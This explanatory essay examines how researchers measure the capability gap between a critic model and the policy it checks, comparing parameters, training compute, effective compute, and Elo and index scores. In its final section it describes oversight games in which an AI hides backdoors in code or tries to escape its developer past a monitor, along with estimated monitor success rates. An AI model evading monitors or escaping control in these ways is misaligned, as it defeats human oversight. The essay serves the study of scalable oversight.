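# How to define the capability gap between a critic model and the policy model it checks

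## What a critic and a policy are, and why the gap between them is measured

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's answer and writes comments pointing out errors. The model that wrote the answer is the policy. The rater, usually a person but sometimes a model standing in for one, gives the final judgment on the answer. Companies that build chat systems depend on raters because human judgments guide a good part of the training, and a rater who misses an error in effect rewards it. The critic is meant to make such errors easier to see. This work is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models whose output people can no longer check reliably on their own.

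Papers tend to call the critic "weaker" or "stronger" than the policy, and the capability gap is the difference in ability that those words refer to. Researchers measure it in several ways, and for the same pair of models the measures can differ on how wide the gap is and even on which model is ahead.

### A program, a comment and a decision

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives an example of a critic checking a policy. The request is for a Python function that opens files only within one folder. ChatGPT, the policy, writes a function that checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's name. CriticGPT, the critic, reads the request and the program and comments that this check is insecure, because a folder with a similar name would pass it, and so would a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). It also suggests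 a safer function. A person then decides whether the comment is right and whether to accept the program.

The raters in that study were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they took around fifty minutes to review one program by hand. When McAleese and colleagues gave them the critic's comments to start from, the contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. They needed to delete some comments because the critic reports nonexistent bugs far more often than people do.

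The same team ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critic's comment, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. A second contractor, working without comments, lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% seems to cover only answers the critic had flagged, but the critic clearly found problems that people had missed.

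Critics that read code are now in common use. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers who work with AI review comments, the most frequent complaint was that the comments were incomplete, a problem 54% met at least half the time. The people who decide whether to accept code may also be checking it less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review of code in open-source AI repositories declined as signs of automation grew.

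The arrangement is not specific to code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the closest predecessor of CriticGPT, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their human author had inserted on purpose, and raters found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. Saunders and colleagues also distinguished three tasks: answering the question, judging whether an answer contains a flaw, and describing the flaw. A model may be good at one of these and poor at another.

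The critics in this field write comments in plain language. The word "critic" has an older meaning in machine learning that can mislead here. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic," which is a value network, estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation. The training algorithm uses that estimate, a number that no rater reads, to adjust the actor. "Policy" keeps its reinforcement learning meaning, the rule by which a system picks its next action. For a language model, the action is the text it produces.

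### The terms that every comparison uses

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts and that determine its output for a given input. The "1.7B" in Qwen3-1.7B means that the model has 1.7 billion of them. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Most of it goes into pre-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the first stage, when the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good code reviews. Reinforcement learning is training by reward and penalty, where the reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that results for different models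 are comparable.

Ground truth is the correct verdict on an answer, established independently of the models under test. Without it, nobody can count how many errors a critic missed. For some tasks it is easy to establish. Saunders and colleagues, among other tasks, used the addition of two six-digit numbers, where a few lines of code can check both the sum and whether a digit the critic named is actually wrong.

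Other tasks need more care. Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) built *TrussTutor-Bench*, a benchmark of 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. They solved each problem by two independent methods and included it only if the results agreed to within one part in ten thousand, or a similarly small margin, and a person had checked it. They then generated a worked student solution from each verified solution, planted one error in some of the student solutions, and recorded the step containing the error.

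Open-ended programming often has no such procedure. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working programs and describe each bug as though they had caught it in a review. The researchers then knew at least one bug that the critic should find. On average, the planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the ones models make by themselves, so a critic's score on planted bugs may not carry over to the policy's own mistakes.

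### What a stated gap is for

One reason researchers measure the gap is to choose which models to test. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the common framing of the situation that worries them, in which a weaker but trusted judge oversees a powerful but untrusted model. To study this situation now, they need a pair of models with the same imbalance, often with a small model standing in for the human overseer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired a critic of 1.7 billion parameters with a policy of 8 billion. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the critic alone solved 40.00% and the policy alone solved 71.67%. When the policy revised its answers using the critiques, it reached 75.00%. This is weak evidence, because the gain was only two problems and the revision gave the policy a second attempt that the baseline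 lacked. The choice of pair still matters to the result, because a gain from a critic as able as the policy would have been much less interesting.

A stated gap also lets readers compare papers, provided the papers mean the same thing by it, which at present they often do not. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), in which the weak model supplies labels instead of comments, describes its two weak models as having different gaps in compute from a strong model of 14 billion parameters. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses models of 1, 3.8 and 7 billion parameters to check the reasoning of others and labels all of them "substantially weaker". A model of 7 billion parameters is therefore weak in that paper, while a model of 8 billion is the strong partner in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. Both labels are correct because each is relative to a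 partner, but a reader comparing a success at "weak-to-strong" oversight in one paper with a failure in another cannot tell from the labels whether the gaps were similar.

The most ambitious use of the gap is to predict how well oversight will work when the policy is far stronger than any available rater. Nobody can test that case yet, so researchers measure oversight at the gaps they can create and extrapolate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as a difference in a general rating. It estimates that at a gap of 400 points, a chain of overseers would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and about 9% of the time in a simulation of an AI trying to escape its developer.

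Such a forecast is only as good as the measure it relies on, and the rater's own knowledge can distort that measure. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This pattern is consistent with people using their own answer when they know it and deferring to the model when they don't. People who know things the model doesn't can do well this way even if they are bad at catching its errors, and their advantage shrinks as models learn more.

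### One pair, four rankings

The models and figures in this example are invented. The policy is a large model that its developer fine-tuned heavily on programming. The critic is smaller and a year newer, and its developer fine-tuned it on code reviews.

| Measure (invented figures) | Policy | Critic | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 70 billion | Policy |
| General ability score, combined from many comparisons | 1,400 | 1,450 | Critic |
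| Programming tasks solved alone | 80% | 60% | Policy |
| Wrong programs correctly identified as wrong | 55% | 75% | Critic |

These numbers are consistent. A newer model can do more with fewer parameters if its training data and methods are better. A general score covers many tasks, so a model that writes letters and summarises well can score higher overall while being worse at programming. Training on code reviews teaches a model where bugs tend to occur, which is a different skill from writing correct programs. Suppose also that both models wrongly object to 10% of correct programs, so the critic's lead in the last row does not come from objecting to everything.

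Different measures also give different gaps for real critics and policies. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model part-way through its training), so they have no gap in parameters. CriticGPT then received less fine-tuning compute. Yet the researchers roughly extrapolate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT.

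Apostolakis and colleagues found that thirteen models ranged from 64.5% to 97.0% in solving truss problems, but all detected between 90.4% and 100% of the planted errors. The best and worst solvers therefore differed by more than 30 points in solving but by less than 10 in finding errors. The errors were of only two kinds and appeared in otherwise correct work, so harder ones might have separated the models more. On a single problem, a model can succeed at either skill and fail at the other. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes a tutor built on GPT-4 that solved one problem but misplaced the first error in someone else's solution, and failed another problem but correctly judged a solution to it as error-free. Over the whole set, though, solving and assessing were strongly related.

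The invented pair shows how a single figure can mislead a reader. Suppose the experimenters report only that a critic of 70 billion parameters helped raters check a policy of 400 billion. A reader may conclude that oversight works when the overseer is almost six times smaller. But the policy gets 200 of 1,000 programs wrong, and the critic identifies 150 of those, while the policy would identify 110 when reviewing its own work. The critic is the better error finder, so the experiment has little bearing on the case people fear, in which the checker is worse at finding errors than the policy. Another reader, going by the general score, would class the same experiment as a strong critic checking a weak policy and might never read it.

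The right measure of the gap depends on its use. Someone choosing a critic and policy pair has to know in what respect the critic falls short, and whether a human overseer would fall short in the same respect. Comparing results across papers requires a figure that each team can obtain in the same way. Prediction is the most demanding use, because the measure has to remain meaningful when the policy is far more capable than every rater, which is when ground truth is hardest to get.

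## Comparing the two models by parameters and training compute

Size is the easiest measure of the gap to obtain. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can look up the number of parameters without running any tests, and the number doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. Experimenters can also vary size in steps. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, which the blogger tmychow treats as a natural experiment in scaling in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. An experimenter could keep the largest as the policy and try the others as critics to see how small a critic can get before its comments stop helping.

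Within a family like this, larger models are usually more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one ability score for each of 179 models. Among the models with available training compute figures, the score rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute.

### One family with the architecture and data held fixed

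*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) defined the gap by pre-training compute. The paper tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full ability of a much stronger model, using pre-trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The largest model had about ten million times the pre-training compute of the smallest, and all of them shared the same general architecture and pre-training data. This design is still worth copying, though the models are now old.

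The supervisors supplied labels without comments, so they were not critics in the sense used here. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, and then fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure its performance with perfect supervision. They repeated this for many combinations of model sizes and plotted the results against compute, expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's.

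If a supervisor becomes less useful as it gets smaller, holding the architecture and data fixed rules out most other explanations. If the models came from different companies, the small one might have seen fewer chess games in training or had an older design. The models in the GPT-4 series differ in how much training they had and in the network size that goes with it, so the amount of training is the natural explanation.

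Even with this much control, the effect of the same compute gap varied widely by task. On 22 language datasets, the student closed more than 20% of the distance between its supervisor's performance and its own best, even when the two models were many orders of magnitude apart in compute, and the largest students often closed more than half. On chess puzzles, the student could close over 40% when the compute gap was small, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. The third task was predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people had preferred, as a reward model does when it stands in for human ratings during training. On that task the student usually closed about 10%, and almost never more than 20%, even at fairly small compute gaps. Knowing only that one model had a thousand times the compute of the other therefore isn't enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

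A model series also includes models of intermediate size. In the chess experiments, Burns and colleagues had the small model train a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one, which trained the final student. Training in several small steps worked better than in one large step, especially for the larger students. In preliminary trials, the same method helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on predicting preferences.

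Even here, larger models did worse than smaller ones on some of the language datasets when trained on correct answers, a pattern known as inverse scaling. On those datasets, the "weak" model by compute was better at the task. The paper's label "GPT-2-level" can also mislead, because that supervisor is a small model from the GPT-4 series, not GPT-2 itself.

People also can't be placed on a scale of training compute. Burns and colleagues use a small model in place of a human supervisor, but they acknowledge that today's weak models may make different errors from those people will make when supervising models more able than themselves. A thousandfold compute gap between two models therefore can't be converted into a measure of how far a human rater is behind a policy.

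### Counting parameters

Few groups outside the large developers have a series like OpenAI's. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with public models, using Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. But Qwen and Llama differ in training data and design as well as size, so the gap in this experiment doesn't come from compute alone.

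To place their pair on the compute axis of the original paper, the EleutherAI researchers needed to convert parameters into compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If developers increase the number of tokens in proportion to the parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count:

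compute ∝ parameters × tokens, and tokens ∝ parameters, so compute ∝ parameters²

Llama 3 8B has 16 times the parameters of its supervisor and, by this rule, about 256 times the training compute. The pair from Jin and colleagues in the previous section, at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, differs by a factor of less than 5 in parameters and, by the same rule, about 22 in compute. Both ratios are legitimate descriptions of the gap, but they sound very different. The rule also overestimates the compute gap when a developer trains the small model on far more text than the rule assumes.

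The parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model is ambiguous. Many of its layers contain sub-networks called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used to process a given token. Mistral Large 4, launched in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). For each token, it uses 4 of 128 experts plus one that all tokens share. The active count rises to 52 billion if it includes the layers that convert text into numbers and back.

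Consider a hypothetical dense model with 70 billion parameters, all of which are active for every token. Mistral Large 4 has 15 times as many total parameters but only 70% as many active ones. Under the square rule, its training compute would be 225 times the dense model's based on total parameters, or about half based on active parameters. The active count is better for estimating compute because it determines how much calculation each token takes, while the total count determines how much memory the model needs. Neither count is enough to establish how capable the model is.

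The total parameter count also grew faster than the active count. The previous model in the line had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to NVIDIA's developer documentation page *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. In the next version, the total grew by more than half and the active count by about a fifth.

When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, outsiders can try to estimate it from the hardware. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports a training run of roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, while Maier gives 3,800. That comes to between five and six million chip-hours. Converting chip-hours to operations requires knowing what share of their maximum speed the chips reached, and a modest error in that share can easily change the estimate more than the difference between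 the two chip counts does.

### Training after pre-training, and time to think

Mistral released the public preview of Large 4 while reinforcement learning was still under way, as ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* noted. According to Mistral, three more weeks of it raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line coding, from 28% to 41%. Part of the gain may come from different test conditions, because Mistral measured the preview score itself and the later score appears under an outside index. Still, an experimenter who used the preview as critic and the later release as policy would report a parameter gap of zero between two models that probably differ a good deal at coding.

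The released model also has three reasoning modes (low, medium and high), which control how much reasoning it writes out before it answers. All three have the same parameters and training compute. Measures of training don't include the compute the model uses to reason when it answers.

Training compute can rank two models in the wrong order, as it probably does for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Compute grew around a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, yet it outperforms GPT-4.5 on useful tasks such as coding and search. On the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 with its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. The best models on that scale improve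 by about 0.55 a year, so GPT-5 was about a year ahead of GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, attributes this to post-training, the stage that follows pre-training and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason at length let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In an example with invented but plausible budgets, Epoch AI describes a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, and could now be matched with $20 million and $2 million. It presents the factor of ten as a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies by benchmark.

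According to tmychow, GPT-4.5 had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and its benchmark results were at or above the trend extrapolated from the Llama 3 models. Compute predicted its ability well relative to other models whose developers relied mainly on pre-training, but not relative to models trained with a competing method. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

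The term "training compute" needs a definition. Epoch AI's comparison counts only the final training run. If compute for experiments is included, GPT-5 probably took more than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. The same question applies to a small critic trained on reviews written by a large model. Its developer could accurately report a tiny training run, even though much of the critic's skill came from the large model's training.

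### Effective compute

Researchers have tried to repair compute as a measure by correcting for better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability that a training method gets out of a given amount of compute. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a model trained *t* years after the reference date has

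effective compute = raw compute × *g*^*t*

Suppose a developer trains a policy with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and two years later another developer trains a critic with 1 × 10²⁵. By raw compute, the critic is nine times weaker. If efficiency triples every year, it improves by 3 × 3 = 9 times over those two years, so the critic's effective compute is also 9 × 10²⁵ and the two models are level by this measure.

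The difficulty is that nobody knows *g* at all precisely. Ho and colleagues estimate it with a simple equation, in which *C* is a model's ability score, *F* its training compute and *b* the quality of its training method:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much ability rises with extra compute when the method stays the same. The researchers measured it in three families of Meta's models, with four models in each, and took the average, 0.168. They then used this *k* to calculate *b* for every model whose compute they knew, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. A rise in *b* raises ability as much as multiplying compute by e^(rise/*k*), which here is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. On this central estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about sixfold every year.

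The result is very sensitive to *k*. If extra compute adds little ability, then better methods must explain most of the observed progress, and the estimate of *g* rises sharply. The slope for Llama 3.1 was 0.12, against 0.18 and 0.20 for the two earlier families, and this difference alone raises the estimated yearly gain from 4 or 5 times to about 20 times. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. They also calculated the gain among the models with the best methods for their date, rather than the most able models, and got about 9 times a year.

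The table applies these estimates to the same critic, trained two years after the policy with a ninth of its compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Critic's effective compute, relative to the policy's |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | Bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues | 0.11 |
| 3× | The example above | 1 |
| 4× | Slope from Llama 2 | 1.8 |
| 5× | Slope from the original Llama | 2.8 |
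| 6× | Central estimate | 4 |
| 9× | Models with the best methods for their date | 9 |
| 20× | Slope from Llama 3.1 | 44 |
| 50× | Top of the range | 278 |

Depending on the rate, the same critic has between a ninth of the policy's effective compute and nearly 300 times as much, and it is the stronger model at every rate above three. An author could cite the same paper for a low estimate to present the experiment as weak-to-strong oversight, or for a high one to dismiss it.

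The spread is less worrying in units of ability, because ability grows only with the logarithm of compute. With the central values, the critic leads by 2 × 0.297 − 0.168 × ln 9, or about 0.22 points, which is roughly five months of progress at the frontier. Taking *k* and the yearly rise in *b* from one family at a time gives leads from 0.08 to 0.54 points, or two months to a year. That range is still too wide for fine distinctions, but it is a better guide than the ratios in the table.

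The equation can also convert the 0.56-point difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 into a difference in compute. It gives about 28 times more compute with the central slope, 16 times with the slope from Llama 2, and over 100 times with the slope from Llama 3.1. Part of the 0.56 points comes from the extra reasoning GPT-5 does before it answers, so even the lowest of these figures does not reflect training alone.

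A yearly rate is an average over the leading models, and neither the critic nor the policy has to be typical of its year. A company may be a year behind the best methods, or a new technique may produce several years' worth of gain in a few months, as the reasoning techniques of 2024 seem to have done. Ho and colleagues also point out that they assume efficiency improves equally fast at every scale of compute, which they lacked the data to test. More basically, the efficiency correction comes from test scores, whereas size was appealing because it could be known before any testing. Anyone with scores for both the critic and the policy could compare those directly.

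### When a size gap is a sound description

The gap in parameters or compute describes the difference between two models well when they belong to the same family and their developer trained both with the same recipe, including post-training. The GPT-4 series models meet this condition because Burns and colleagues started with versions that had no post-training and fine-tuned them in the same way. Meta's Llama 3 models come close. tmychow reasonably assumes that methods improved little over the eight months in which they appeared, although the odd slope for Llama 3.1 suggests that the same compute may produce different amounts of ability in different families. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, breaks the condition even within a family, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimates.

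Under these conditions, an author can fairly write that the critic had a hundredth of the policy's pre-training compute and is the weaker model overall. Checking which model does better on the task itself is still worthwhile, because larger models did worse on some datasets. The compute ratio also doesn't show that the small model is weak in the same places as the larger model in its family, which is a separate and less settled question.

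Parameter counts and training compute are an unsound way to describe the capability gap when the models come from different developers or different years, when only one is a mixture-of-experts model, or when only one was trained in long reasoning. They are also unsound when one model was specially trained as a critic. CriticGPT, for example, was much better at finding planted bugs than ChatGPT models of the same size. Parameter counts are still worth reporting in all these cases because a critic with fewer active parameters needs less computation per token, which matters a lot to someone who wants to check every answer a policy produces.

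## Comparing them by a general ability score

General ability scores combine many results into one number per model. Most are either Elo ratings, which come from contests between models, or indices, which combine benchmark results.

### Elo ratings from votes

The Elo system began as a way to rate chess players, and the website Chatbot Arena adapted it to language models. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. If the policy has a rating of *P* and the critic a rating of *C*, the critic's chance of winning a vote is

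chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((*P* − *C*) / 400))

For a critic 400 points behind, the exponent is 400/400 = 1, so the chance is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or 9.1%. The chance is 36% at 100 points behind, 24% at 200, and about 1% at 800. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess that make the odds change by a factor of ten for every 400 points.

Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predicted chances unchanged. The formula also covers pairs that have never been compared directly. If the policy is 200 points above a third model, and that model is 200 points above the critic, the policy should beat the critic ten times out of eleven. The prediction can be wrong if the critic is good at the kind of request the policy handles badly, since a single rating doesn't show how a model's ability varies across kinds of request.

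Ratings reflect differences that a parameter count misses. Engels and colleagues list the Arena ratings of the fourteen models they used in early 2025. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters had 1192 points and Alibaba's Qwen2 with 72 billion had 1187, so they were nearly level although Qwen2 was eight times larger. Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3 both have 70 billion parameters, but Llama 3.3 was 48 points ahead, which means voters should prefer its answer about 57% of the time.

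A win here means that a visitor preferred one answer to another. Visitors did not ask either model to find mistakes in the other's work, so a critic that loses ten votes out of eleven to the policy could be either good or bad at spotting the policy's errors.

### An index built from benchmarks

Models from different years have often taken few of the same benchmarks because, as Epoch AI points out, benchmarks tend to saturate (the best models score near the maximum) within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the approach of Ho and colleagues, can still compare such models by linking benchmarks through the models that took them. If an old model and an intermediate one took an easy benchmark, and the intermediate one and a new one took a hard benchmark, the overlap is enough to place all three models and both benchmarks on one scale.

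Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent, except that the slope varies by benchmark instead of being the same for every contest. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

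A benchmark's slope affects how much a gap in ECI changes the score. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
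|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

A critic with a general ability score of 140 and a policy with a score of 150 would be 47 percentage points apart on ARC-AGI but 20 apart on WeirdML. If both general scores were 20 points higher, the two models would score almost the same on ARC-AGI. An experimenter who compares them on a single benchmark can make the gap look large or small by choosing the benchmark. An index over many benchmarks is much harder to manipulate this way.

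Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have been on average 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or four months of progress. Smaller gaps are often within the margin of error. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 an ECI of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an ECI of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so these scores are weak evidence that o1 is the less capable model.

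A single ability score summarises a model's benchmark results better than one might expect. Ho and colleagues used each model's score to predict its results on individual benchmarks, and the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A related analysis found a second component in benchmark results that roughly matches this pattern.

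A general score is more likely to be misleading for a critic than for most models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its field, and a model fine-tuned on code reviews is highly specialised. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. If the critic and policy both work on code, the software score is a closer match than the general score, though it is still based on doing software tasks rather than reviewing code.

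The index also describes each model at its best. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, when a model has results at several levels of reasoning effort, the fit uses its highest result on each benchmark. If someone runs a critic with little reasoning to limit the cost of checking every answer, that critic is weaker than the model with the published score. The same applies to other indices. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tie at 53 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, but both scores come from the models' maximum settings, and Astra's cost per task was about 40% of Fable's.

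Finally, ECI may overstate the ability of open-weight models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks than developers of closed models do. Researchers who want to fine-tune their own critic usually need an open-weight model. If they pair it with a closed policy, the true gap may be wider than the difference in ECI.

### From a general gap to success at oversight

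A gap in general ability helps forecast whether oversight will succeed only if the two are related in some regular way. Engels and colleagues tried to measure that relationship with four games, each between an overseer, which the paper calls Guard, and an opponent that tries to get past it, called Houdini. The overseer reaches its own verdict or chooses its own moves, so it acts as both critic and rater.

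In Mafia, one of six players has a secret hostile role, and the others try to identify that player through discussion and voting. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who can't see the source text behind the question picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a flaw in a program that the overseer then reviews. In Wargames, the opponent plays an AI that tries to escape from its developer, the overseer plays the monitor, and a third model narrates events and decides whether the escape succeeded.

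The researchers played the models against each other and recorded how often each overseer beat each opponent. They used these win rates to calculate two Elo ratings for each model in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They then compared these ratings with the models' Arena ratings, which they used as the measure of general ability.

They expected the relation to have three parts. Below some level of general ability a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements don't help, as with a toddler at chess. Then the game rating rises in a straight line. Above some higher level the model already plays as well as anyone can, as with two perfect players at noughts and crosses, and further ability adds nothing. If *g* is the general rating, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the points where the line bends, and *s* is the rating on the lower plateau, then

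game rating = *s*, if *g* is below *g*₁

game rating = *s* + *α*(*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂

game rating = *s* + *α*(*g*₂ − *g*₁), if *g* is above *g*₂

The slope *α* is the number of game points a model gains per point of general rating. To test this shape, Engels and colleagues had models write programs for a counting game in which the player who reaches 21 wins. The programs' ratings showed all three parts, with some stray points among the weaker models. In the oversight games, the tested models might not have covered all three parts, so the researchers used a statistical criterion to choose between a straight line and a line with one or both plateaus.

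The slopes differed by game and by role.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success of oversight at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays about level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises more steeply than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays about level | 9.4% |

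An example with a single overseer shows how much the slope matters. Suppose an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability would also be equal in the game, and the opponent then becomes 400 points more able in general. With a slope of 0.2, the opponent gains 0.2 × 400 = 80 game points, and the overseer's chance of winning under the Elo formula is 1/(1 + 10^(80/400)), or 39%. With a slope of 1, the opponent gains the full 400 points and the overseer's chance falls to 9%. The last column of the next table repeats the calculation for a game that favours the overseer by 200 points when both sides have equal general ability.

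| Opponent's slope | Game points gained from 400 general points | Overseer's chance from a level start | Overseer's chance with a 200-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 39% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 24% | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 24% |
| 2 | 800 | 1% | 3% |

The general gap is 400 points in every cell, but the chance of successful oversight ranges from 1% to 76%. A reader who knows only the general gap can't tell which cell applies.

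Engels and colleagues report success rates for chains of overseers. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's success rate is the product of the rates for each step. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and the game favours the overseer by 400 points at equal ability. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together, so the chain does better. If the game favours neither side at equal ability, the chain does worse, because two steps at 24% each give less than 6%, compared with 9% for one step. The researchers calculated the result for every number of steps from 1 to 20 and reported the highest success rate.

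The percentages are estimates from fitted lines, and nobody ran the chains. The calculation treats each step as independent, although an overseer that misses a problem at one step may well make the next step harder. It also assumes that the lines don't plateau. The fourteen models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so a gap of 400 is wider than any in the data.

The four percentages can't be ranked against each other directly either. A judge in Debate who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, so 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The debates also used only 20 questions from each dataset. The 9.4% for Wargames is close to the 9.1% that the plain Elo formula gives, but for a different reason. The opponent's rating in Wargames barely changes with general ability, so the low figure must come mainly from the overseer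 starting far behind, and much of that disadvantage would remain if the general gap were zero.

The steep slope for Backdoor Code comes from programming ability. Stronger opponents did better because more of their altered programs worked. When Engels and colleagues counted only working programs, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the reviewer. A developer worried about models that hide flaws more cleverly would therefore learn little from the slope.

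Still, the method is sound in outline, and someone running an oversight experiment could copy it. It measures how performance at the oversight task itself changes with general ability, separately for the overseer and the model it oversees, which most experiments don't do. The slopes come from models of early 2025, and I expect few of them to carry over to current models.

### What else raises a score

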